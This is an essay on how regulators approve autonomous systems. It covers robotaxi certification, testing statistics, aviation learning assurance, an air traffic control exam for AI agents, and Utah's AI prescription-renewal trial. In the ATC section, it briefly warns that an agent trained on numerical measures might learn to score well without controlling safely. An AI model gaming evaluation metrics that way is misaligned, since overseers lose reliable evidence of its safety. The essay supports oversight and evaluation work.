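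The authority can run tests to confirm the company's results. The draft guidance lets it test inside, at the boundary of, or outside the taxi's operating conditions. Testing outside them shows whether the taxi detects that it shouldn't be driving. If the software helped cause a collision during testing, a proposed clarification would have the company find the root cause and show that the problem has been dealt with before approval.

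After approval, the company must keep monitoring the taxi by recording safety-relevant data, reporting critical events promptly and sending regular reports on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft threshold for injuries, "medical attention", could cover somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants any American version to require more, including the distance driven. Ten crashes would be alarming over a million miles but an excellent record over a billion, so the number of crashes is hard to interpret without the distance.

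The main gap is remote assistance, which the working group listed among the topics that the first version doesn't address. In October, Britain suggested that new requirements might cover what a car does when expected remote assistance doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

#### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires the software to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", the standard Britain uses for its pilot scheme. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a general concept. It lets manufacturers choose how to apply the concept as long as they explain their approach, and it treats no approach as better than the others.

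The choice of human benchmark can determine whether a car passes certification. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a taxi that is travelling at 30 mph and needs 13 metres to stop under hard braking. A human driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds travels 11 metres before braking and stops about a metre short of the child. One who reacts in 1.2 seconds travels 16 metres before braking and hits the child at about 17 mph. A manufacturer that uses the slower driver as its benchmark could classify the collision as unavoidable for a careful driver.

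A competent and careful driver is hard to define. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for level 3 cars, includes two computer models of such a driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other braked much earlier than the real drivers. A car could therefore be safer than one of the regulation's models and more dangerous than the other.

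Carmakers and consumer advocates both told NHTSA in February that the standard lacks objective criteria. The Alliance wants measurable tests that manufacturers can apply themselves, and calls the draft's flat ban on causing collisions unachievable. Consumer Reports, however, wants an independent party to check the safety case. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so Consumer Reports fears that without such a check, safety cases will be "unreviewed self-attestations".

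The Alliance also argues that rules about a company's internal processes don't guarantee any minimum level of safety, and that outside review doesn't make them less subjective. It is right that a well-run company can still build a dangerous car, but developers can tune software to pass a fixed list of tests. Japan's representative explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that the UN group chose to rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single performance metric.

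This approach depends heavily on the reviewers. Two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer needs only one approval to sell in every participating country, so it has a reason to apply to the least demanding authority. Governments started a workshop in October to compare how they interpret the rules. That month, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

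### Rare failures

However careful the reviewer, showing that a system rarely fails takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that software fails dangerously less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to log those hours. Crediting a human supervisor with a tenfold reduction in risk would cut that to about four months, which is a large part of supervision's appeal.

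The best-known version of this calculation dates from 2016, when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, published *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need

> 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. For 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock, that is about 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

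A car that was only as safe as a human would almost always fail the 275-million-mile test:

| Fatality rate compared with human drivers | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

A developer whose car is twice as safe as a human driver would therefore probably see a death before finishing. The developer would then need about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to make the same claim.

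Fleets are larger now. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, could drive 275 million miles in five months at RAND's assumed pace. But a developer can put thousands of cars on the road without supervisors only after somebody has approved them. Before deployment, the developer has few cars and keeps changing the software, so the mileage needed is still a serious obstacle.

#### Why staging works better for software than for people

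Developers can avoid most of this waiting by testing the dangerous situations themselves. Suppose a cyclist rides up beside a left-turning taxi once in 100 hours of driving, and the company wants such turns to cause at most one collision per 100 million hours. The software can then fail in at most one such turn per million, so the company needs 3 million turns without a collision. Those turns would take 300 million hours on the street, but a thousand simulators each running ten turns a minute would finish them in five hours.

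The same shortcut doesn't work for supervisors, because people who face frequent failures become more alert. Software that has stopped learning, however, reacts to the three-millionth cyclist as it would have to the first. This is an advantage of certification over supervision, provided the software responds to simulated cyclists as it would to real ones.

A simulator can present rare dangers often, but only those its designers included, so a perfect simulated record may not carry over to real roads. Suppose one cyclist in 100,000 wears a reflective cape that the simulator can't reproduce, and the software never recognises such a cyclist. The taxi would then fail in ten turns out of a million, ten times the permitted rate, even though it never failed in simulation. Testing on real roads could reveal the fault, but at one cyclist per 100 hours, the company would wait an average of 10 million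 hours to meet the first cape.

Near misses can provide earlier warning because they are more common than crashes. In October the European Commission presented research on safety indicators, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal moment about 88% of the time. But recognising a crash is easier than predicting one, and software may crash without the near misses that usually precede human crashes, as a taxi that can't detect the reflective cape might do the first time it encounters one.

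The guidance on how much testing is enough is still loose. In April, the European Commission proposed removing references to participant numbers, and to statistical methods for choosing them, from the guidance on testing how people respond when the car hands back control. For another type of test, it proposed encouraging manufacturers to explain such choices with calculations. A reviewer can do the calculation anyway, as with the 20-driver controllability tests.

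### When nobody can trace the code

Aviation engineers faced the limits of testing long before aircraft used neural networks. If a system's failure could destroy an airliner, they usually aim for less than one such failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators therefore look closely at how engineers built the software.

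The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, relies on tracing each requirement to design, code and a test, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

MCAS, the system that pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down, followed a written rule, so an engineer can find the code for each condition in that rule, such as retracted flaps, and test it by changing one condition at a time. This process is good at exposing code that does something nobody asked for, but it doesn't reveal dangers in the rule itself, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

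A neural network that recognises cyclists has no code specific to cyclists. Its program mostly multiplies and adds, and what it has learned is stored in millions of numbers adjusted during training. Processing a single photograph of an empty road runs nearly every line, so a test can cover all the code without showing whether the network would recognise a cyclist. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising cyclists either, so developers provide examples instead.

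Certification thus loses the argument that used to make up for the impossible amount of testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to replace it with what it calls learning assurance, which it set out in guidance in March 2024. For a camera system that finds runways, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developers define the task and the operating conditions, such as daylight landings within a certain range of distances and angles.
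2. They collect images and show that these are accurately labelled and cover all those conditions.
3. They train the network and keep a record of how they did it.
4. They measure its errors on images that they kept out of training, and check that small changes to an image don't cause large changes in the result.
5. They install the network on the aircraft's computer and confirm that it still behaves the same way.

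A reviewer can trace a neural network's requirements to data and test results, though not to particular lines of code. If the network must find runways at dusk, the reviewer can ask how many dusk images the developers used and how many the network got wrong. This would catch a careless omission, but it can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, because no collection of images is large enough. For the most critical functions, designers will probably have to add conventional software that checks or limits what the network does, and then show that the software and the network don't fail together.

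EASA turned this approach into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for systems that finish learning before they enter service. Neither document was binding when EASA's consultation closed. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it doesn't yet show how to certify an AI that works without a supervisor.

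The UN car rules have no special requirements for learned software, and Japan wants to consider some. It is concerned about "end-to-end" driving, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to steer. Wayve, whose software drives London's supervised taxis, is a leading developer of this approach. Japan acknowledged in October that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it warned that their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

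That last problem directly affects approval. If a developer has to identify the root cause of a collision during testing, it can point to a faulty rule when the software is conventional. With an end-to-end model, it may be able to say only that the car misjudged a cyclist and no longer does so after further training. The reviewer then has to ask whether the training fixed the general problem or only that case, and whether it introduced new errors. More simulated tests can help answer these questions, but they can't show why the car misjudged the cyclist.

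### Examining the AI like a trainee

Regulators approve human professionals without examining how their brains reach decisions. A trainee air traffic controller takes a course, handles simulated traffic while instructors watch, and passes if an assessor is satisfied. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents a version of the same exam. The researchers came from the partners in Project Bluebird: the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company.

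The researchers adapted the five-month Basic course that NATS gives all new trainees, whose content follows legal requirements from the Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which of the course's practical objectives a machine should meet. They recreated the exercises in their own simulator and kept the final test exercises hidden from the agents, as the college does with trainees.

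Each agent took three 30-minute test exercises. An instructor watched each one, graded every skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read the reports and rated each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark, so the assessor may forgive an isolated mistake but not a pattern of poor technique. A candidate passes only with a satisfactory rating in every skill.

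#### Do assessors agree?

An exam like this is useful only if different instructors would give similar grades. To check, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run separately. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59. Their agreement was 0.64 on another measure, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Both figures were far higher than chance, and instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

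Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. That is fair for a judgement of skill, but with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors can still disagree considerably about the same run. The written reports and the assessor's review are therefore important, especially when a borderline grade could put a system into use.

#### Unsafe without a near miss

One agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers drew from interviews with experts and training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes that meet the safety requirements. Both took the exam in January 2025, and a revised version of Hawk took it again in August.

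| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades reflect more than whether the agents kept the aircraft apart. The assessor's comments record no breach by either agent of the Basic course's minimum separation, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But the course also teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The comments on Hawk list six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction.

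Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the path of another. A controller could clear it to climb all the way because the two will probably pass at a safe distance, or could stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed. Both plans usually work, but only the second is still safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the radio fails.

A test that counted only breaches would have missed this. Three exercises cover an hour and a half of traffic, so by the rule of three, completing them without a breach shows only that an agent causes fewer than about two breaches an hour. That rate would be terrible for a controller. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they could see that the agents were relying on things going to plan. An expert who judges technique can find a weakness long before it causes an accident, which partly makes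 up for having so few failures to count.

Detailed feedback also helped the agents' developers. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control missed the altitude at which they were supposed to leave the sector. After the revisions, every aircraft reached its agreed level. But the developers had learned from the January reports what went wrong in the test exercises. If Hawk faced the same exercises in August, some of its improvement may be specific to them. Examiners should use new traffic when a machine retakes the test.

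#### What an exam for humans can miss

A trainee who handles three exercises well can probably handle a fourth that is slightly different, and examiners rely on this. Software may fail on a small variation that no person would find difficult. The exam is short because instructors' time is expensive and trainees get tired, but software can run through thousands of variations overnight. Instructors could then concentrate on the most unusual runs. To find those runs, the researchers would need a program that can judge technique, and they are working on numerical measures that match the instructors' opinions. Developers who train an agent on such measures will have to check that it hasn't learned to score well without controlling safely.

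The exam also left out tasks that trainees normally have to do. The agents sent instructions directly through the simulator, so nobody tested radio communication. The researchers also excluded "human factors", which covers how trainees cope with their mistakes, and did not test whether the agents check the altitude that an aircraft reports when it arrives from another sector. Any instructor would worry about a trainee who accepted a plainly absurd altitude, and this test is essential for software because the 737 MAX crashes began with a system that acted on a false reading.

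Software poses some risks that human candidates don't. If the same software controls every sector, the same mistake can happen in all of them at once, whereas one controller's bad habit affects only the traffic that person handles. A software update can also undo a skill that the agent demonstrated last week.

The result provides little evidence about certifying neural networks, because neither agent was one. Hawk follows rules that engineers can read. However, the method doesn't depend on how an agent works, and the team plans to test other types of agent. Passing would be only a first step, as it is for trainees, who need further training before they are licensed to control real traffic.

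### Supervision and certification compared

An exam could supply evidence for either route to approval. The two routes differ in what they ask a regulator to believe:

| | Supervision | Certification of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A person will prevent enough of the harm the AI would cause | The AI rarely causes harm by itself |
| Evidence needed | How the AI fails, and how often supervisors catch those failures in time | Hazard analysis, tests, development records and monitoring in service |
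| Typical failure | The person notices too late, misjudges the problem or trusts the AI | The AI meets a situation that the developers didn't foresee or test |
| Who bears the burden | The supervisor, on every shift, and often the blame afterwards | The developer, mostly before approval, and the authority that reviews its evidence |
| Effect of a software update | Supervisors may face new kinds of failure that they haven't practised | Earlier test results may no longer apply |

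Rare failures make certification slower and more expensive, but a safe car doesn't become more dangerous because its developer can't prove that it is safe. Rare failures do weaken human supervision, because people who seldom see a failure get worse at catching one.

A certified car typically fails when it meets a situation its developer did not foresee. The developer can then add that situation to the tests and improve every car in the fleet, but the improvement comes too late for anyone the car has already hit, whom an attentive supervisor might have saved. A human supervisor typically fails by looking away. The operator can retrain or replace that person, but the next supervisor has the same limits of attention.

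Software updates are awkward for regulators on either route. The London taxi licence doesn't depend on tests of the driving software, so it can remain valid even after an update changes which failures the driver has to catch. For a certified car, an update can make the test results obsolete. The UN group's list of further work includes the question of which updates should count as significant.

The Netherlands presented one possible answer in October, an "AI management system" that would regulate how companies handle data, training, testing and changes. One advertised benefit is that authorities wouldn't have to approve each updated model again. This would let companies fix dangerous faults quickly, which matters when thousands of cars share the same one. But further training can improve a driving network overall while making some kinds of failure worse, as experiments by Terrosi and colleagues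 showed. It would be sensible to require the company to rerun its full set of tests after every update, and the authority to review any update that makes the car worse in even one type of situation.

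## Using supervised operation as evidence for removing the supervisor

Most developers plan to use both routes, one after the other. They start with a driver or doctor in charge, collect data, and then use it to argue that the software can work alone. The plan assumes that the record of a human and an AI working together shows how the AI would perform by itself.

### What a supervised car records

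Interventions are the most common safety event in a test car's log. If a driver brakes because a cyclist is close, the log records the braking but not whether the software would have braked half a second later. The driver may have saved a life or interrupted a car that was doing fine, and either case counts as one intervention.

The number of interventions also depends on what the company tells its drivers. One company may ask them to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while another may ask them to wait until a collision looks likely. Identical cars could then have ten interventions at the first company and one at the second. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* repeats figures from around 2018 of one necessary intervention every 13 miles at Uber and one every 80,000 miles at Waymo. Instructions alone can't plausibly explain a 6,000-fold difference, so Waymo's software was almost certainly better,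 but the figures don't show how much better.

Companies can't fully solve this by giving supervisors better instructions. The longer a supervisor waits to intervene, the more the company learns about what the software would have done, but the greater the risk to the public.

Interventions can also fall because drivers stop paying attention. Suppose the software makes 100 errors a month that a driver should correct, and attentive drivers correct 95. A year later the software is no better, but drivers have grown complacent and correct only 60. The company records 37% fewer interventions, which looks like progress. Most of the 40 missed errors may do no harm, because the road happens to be empty or a cyclist gets out of the way.

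A company can search its logs for near misses that the driver didn't react to. But it usually relies on the car's own sensors to measure how close the car came to something. If the software never registered a cyclist, a near miss with that cyclist may not appear in the log.

Crashes are harder to overlook, but the crash rate belongs to the driver and the software together. Leaving aside needless interventions, the formula for the harm rate can be turned around to give the AI's own failure rate:

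> dangerous failure rate = harm rate / miss rate

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* estimates that ordinary drivers have one injury crash every 2 million miles. Suppose three supervised fleets all match that figure:

| Supervisor's miss rate | Dangerous failures by the AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| 10% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| 50% | 1 per million miles |

The three fleets have the same crash record, but without drivers the first would hurt people 50 times as often as the third. For a given crash record, better drivers imply worse software. A company therefore can't use its supervised crash rate as evidence about the software unless it knows how many failures its drivers miss, which is hard to measure on the road.

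Software updates reduce how much of the supervised driving record applies to the current version. A fleet that drives a million miles a month and gets an update every month has 12 million miles after a year, but only one million with the current version. Counting all 12 million miles as evidence for the current version assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. The developer could freeze the software for the last few months before removing the driver, but this would delay improvements.

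Finally, supervised driving provides little evidence of what the software does after something has gone wrong, because the driver takes over. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A supervising driver would probably have kept the car still and got out to look, so years of supervised testing could easily miss this kind of fault.

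### Replaying the intervention

The usual remedy is to find out in simulation what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Engineers do this roughly as follows:

1. They take the car's recording of the seconds before the intervention.
2. They rebuild the scene in a simulator, including the road and everyone on it.
3. They let the same version of the software keep driving from the moment the human took over.
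4. They check whether the simulated car hits anything, and estimate how badly it would hurt someone.

Waymo published the results of such an exercise in 2020. It covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver on board. Waymo counted 47 collisions or minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. Counting only the real ones would have missed more than half of the events. In nearly all 47 cases, another road user had made a mistake or broken a rule, so the events weren't all failures of the software.

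The result of a replay depends on how the other people in the scene behave. Suppose a driver brakes as the car rolls towards a pedestrian who is about to cross, and engineers replay the scene with the car continuing. If the simulated pedestrian looks up and steps back, the car misses them, and the engineers classify the intervention as unnecessary. If the simulated pedestrian is reading a message, the car hits them. The recording doesn't show how the real pedestrian would have reacted, because the real car braked. Engineers can run the scene many times with different reactions, but they still have to decide how common each reaction is.

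The simulator also has to generate the sensor data the software would have received from positions the real car never reached. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, software entrepreneur Brad Templeton considered radar almost impossible to simulate and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, close to impossible to simulate perfectly. Simulated camera images looked like a good video game. Simulators have improved a lot since 2018, but a developer should still show that the software reacts to simulated scenes as it does to recorded ones, particularly if the software originally failed to see something.

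The larger problem is that engineers can replay only the interventions that supervisors made. Replays can show which of those were necessary, but they can't reveal errors that nobody noticed. To find those errors, engineers can search the rest of the log with newer software or have people review random samples of it. An operator that relies on replays should do both.

Some companies also do the reverse, which Templeton calls shadow driving. A human drives a car fitted with the full set of sensors, and engineers compare the software's decisions with the human's. This is safe because the software controls nothing. But if the software would have steered differently, the recording after that point no longer shows what it would have faced. Shadow driving can therefore test single decisions but not a whole manoeuvre.

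### Should anyone test this way?

Templeton, who once advised Google's self-driving car project, concedes that testing with safety drivers puts the public at risk but argues that the risk can be acceptable. Driving lessons also put the public at risk, and each improves only one learner, while testing one robotaxi can improve the whole fleet. Templeton's test is whether the car and its safety driver together are about as safe as an ordinary person in an ordinary car. If they are, the project is no more dangerous than delivering pizza, and it might eventually save many lives.

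This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to allow a supervised test, because pedestrians are equally safe whether the software or the driver prevents a crash. But Templeton thought the errors of car and driver should be roughly independent, and perhaps even offset each other because drivers pay more attention in complicated traffic. Glare, darkness and complacency all make that less likely. A company can avoid this assumption by measuring the crash rate of car and driver together, though this requires a lot of miles.

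Templeton also argues that nobody will trust a driverless car without a good record on real roads, and that only safety drivers can produce one. The first claim is convincing, but in the second Templeton starts to treat the combined record of the software and the safety driver as a record of the software alone.

Koopman objects to the next stage. In *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman rejects three ways of getting around the impractical amount of testing that a driverless car would need:

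- **Bootstrapping by miles:** the company drives a modest distance without a serious crash, uses that to justify a longer distance, and so on.
- **Phased deployment:** the company starts with a small fleet or easy streets and expands.
- **"Probably perfect" arguments:** the company claims good reason to believe that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and treats each clean mile as further confirmation.

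Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with the first. By the rule of three, n miles without a serious crash put the upper limit on the crash rate at about 3/n. If the next stage is k times as long, the number of crashes the company could expect at that rate is

> 3/n × k × n = 3k

A company that has driven 1 million miles without a serious crash and now plans to drive 10 million could cause 30 serious crashes in that second stage without clearly contradicting its earlier record. The same is true of a company going from 10 million miles to 100 million, because the figure depends only on the tenfold increase. Each stage exposes the public to a risk that the previous stage was too short to rule out.

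A developer could answer that 30 is the worst case, and that it would stop after the first crash or two. This is a good answer if the developer really would stop, since that would limit the damage considerably. But the protection then depends on the promise to stop, so a regulator should ask for that promise in writing, including the number of crashes after which the developer would stop.

Phased deployment limits how many people an unsafe car can hurt, which is a good reason to start small. However, a clean record on quiet streets is weak evidence of safety on busy ones. The third argument depends on confidence in the software before the miles are driven, and a learned driving system that must handle everything on a public road is unlikely to be perfect.

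Koopman concludes that "Driver-out 'safety testing' is unsafe" and that bootstrapping won't fix it. The disagreement with Templeton is narrower than it sounds, since Koopman accepts supervised tests if the operator can show that the supervision works, but rejects removing the driver to learn whether the car is safe without one. On that view, the evidence has to be good enough before the first driverless trip, and driverless miles can only confirm it. This is hard on developers, but I see no other approach that is fair to pedestrians, who haven't agreed to be part of the test.

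### Nuro's year with a driver

Uber abandoned its own driving software after the crash in Tempe, as Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, recalls. It now works with Nuro, which supplies the software, and Lucid, which builds the electric cars. Lucid (2025) announced the San Francisco Bay Area as the home of their joint programme, and the partners took about a year to get from supervised tests to empty seats:

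| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nuro starts testing on public roads with a safety driver |
| April 2026 | Some Uber employees begin to take supervised rides |
| April or May 2026 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless tests |
| November 2026 | Driverless tests begin |
| Early 2027 | Planned launch to the public |

The first two dates come from Nuro, which also needed a separate permit from the state's utilities regulator to carry passengers with a driver on board. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) dates the DMV permit to May, while InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates it to April. Either way, the DMV approved driverless tests after about five months of supervised driving in this car. Nuro already had driverless experience, since it held a permit for a driverless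 delivery robot, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. But the companies kept the driver for about another six months, so they, not the regulator, chose when to remove the driver.

Nuro had nearly 100 test cars in several American cities. If all of them had driven day and night at 25 mph from December to November, they would have covered about 21 million miles. At the human rate of one injury crash per 2 million miles, they would have had 10 or 11 injury crashes, enough for a rough comparison of supervised cars with ordinary drivers. But 21 million miles is less than a tenth of the 275 million that RAND calculated for deaths. The cars presumably drove much less than 21 million miles, and Nuro probably changed the software during that time.

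So the case for removing the driver must rest mainly on other evidence. Faisal reports that Nuro also used large-scale simulation and ran the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they had to deal with pedestrians and with vehicles that ignored the right of way. The closed course is particularly useful for testing behaviour that supervised driving leaves out. As GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) points out, the car now has to stop predictably on its own and explain the pause to a passenger who can no longer ask the driver.

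The first driverless tests cover only Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Uber employees will be the first to ride, and the partners have moved the public launch from late 2026 to early 2027. In Houston, the cars still have safety operators. The small area and delayed launch are signs of caution, but they also make this the kind of phased deployment Koopman criticises. Unlike employees, who can decline a ride, pedestrians in Palo Alto can't opt out of encountering the cars.

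The partners could use the transition to test their predictions. Before removing the driver, Nuro could state how many collisions and awkward stops its replays imply per 100,000 miles, then compare that with the driverless record in the same four cities. If the cars did much worse than predicted, the replays would have missed something, and the company could find that out before the fleet grows. Uber has committed to at least 35,000 of these cars, according to Electrek.

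### The record without a driver

Waymo has the strongest published evidence that driverless cars can be safe. In 2025 its researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and excluding motorways.

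Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The confidence interval for the 85% figure is wide (39% to 99%) because crashes that severe are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be a major improvement.

The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo's own staff did the study. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many human crashes were missing. The miles also come from several versions of the software and are too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths. None of this seems likely to account for the whole 85% difference. However, the record includes help from Waymo's remote assistants, so it measures the whole service and not the software alone.

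The main difficulty for a company that still has drivers in its cars is that Waymo could collect this evidence only after removing its own drivers. Waymo's record shows that a developer can go from supervised tests to cars that are safer than human-driven ones, but not that the supervised data were enough to know this in advance, since Cruise also went through a supervised stage. It also provides no evidence about Nuro's software, which is a different product in a different car.

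### Utah's prescription renewals

A medical trial that began in Utah in January 2026 offers a cleaner way to collect the data. In it, an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. A patient answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and the AI decides whether to renew the prescription or pass the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The state has promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company follows a contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

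The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the doctors withdraw:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

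This design avoids the worst problem with a test car. The AI finishes its decision before a doctor reviews it, so the record shows exactly what it would have done alone. Phase 2 is a clever intermediate step, because doctors stop reviewing decisions before they take effect but still check every one afterward. Road testing has no equivalent step, because a safety driver can't undo a turn the car has already made.

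#### What the doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

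The 97% figure is flattering because a renewal counts as wrong only if two doctors object. If each doctor independently spots 80% of bad renewals, both would flag only 64% of them. The second opinion still helps separate real errors from differences in style, and the second doctors overruled about two thirds of the objections. But a safety case should also report the 91% figure.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know about it either. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI checks a database of medicines a pharmacy has dispensed, while a full medical record would also contain laboratory results, allergies and recent hospital visits. The Office decided to encourage patients to share their records but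 not to require it, partly because pharmacists and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without them. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the service is worse than existing care, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent of the AI. The state has started its own review, which should at least reduce the reliance on doctors employed by Doctronic.

Doctors also reviewed the 28% of cases in which the AI declined to renew. They thought it was right in 69% of these and too cautious in the rest. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who need their medicine, but it would also weaken the evidence. The doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the cautious version recommended, and the new version would also approve borderline cases that the old one declined.

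The number of completed cases is small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. The 72% approval rate therefore presumably leaves out many requests that never reached a decision.

#### When is the AI ready?

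The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase 1: how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The list sets no figure that the AI must reach. In April, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promised that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase 1 before phase 2 begins, which leaves the state wide discretion over what that means.

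Accounts of the phases also differ. The agreement counts the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This matters because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. For phase 2, the agreement requires a review of every decision, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases. With 1,000 patients, a 10% check would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below 3%, instead of 0.3%.

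In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a reasonable defence of phase 1, but the board was worried about the AI eventually renewing prescriptions by itself. The American College of Physicians (ACP) shares this concern and argues that a refill request can be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The trial was still in phase 1 in August.

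The state has since proposed keeping some supervision. The *Policy Memorandum* recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For certain blood thinners, it recommends that the AI ask about signs of bleeding and pass any positive answer to a doctor, with a compulsory doctor's visit after about 90 days. Changing the rules mid-trial makes the results harder to compare, but keeping a dangerous rule would be worse. The proposal also shows that a developer doesn't have to remove the supervisor from every case at once.

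The memorandum also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wants those limits removed for renewals in the trial. Once no doctor approves a prescription, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible for it.

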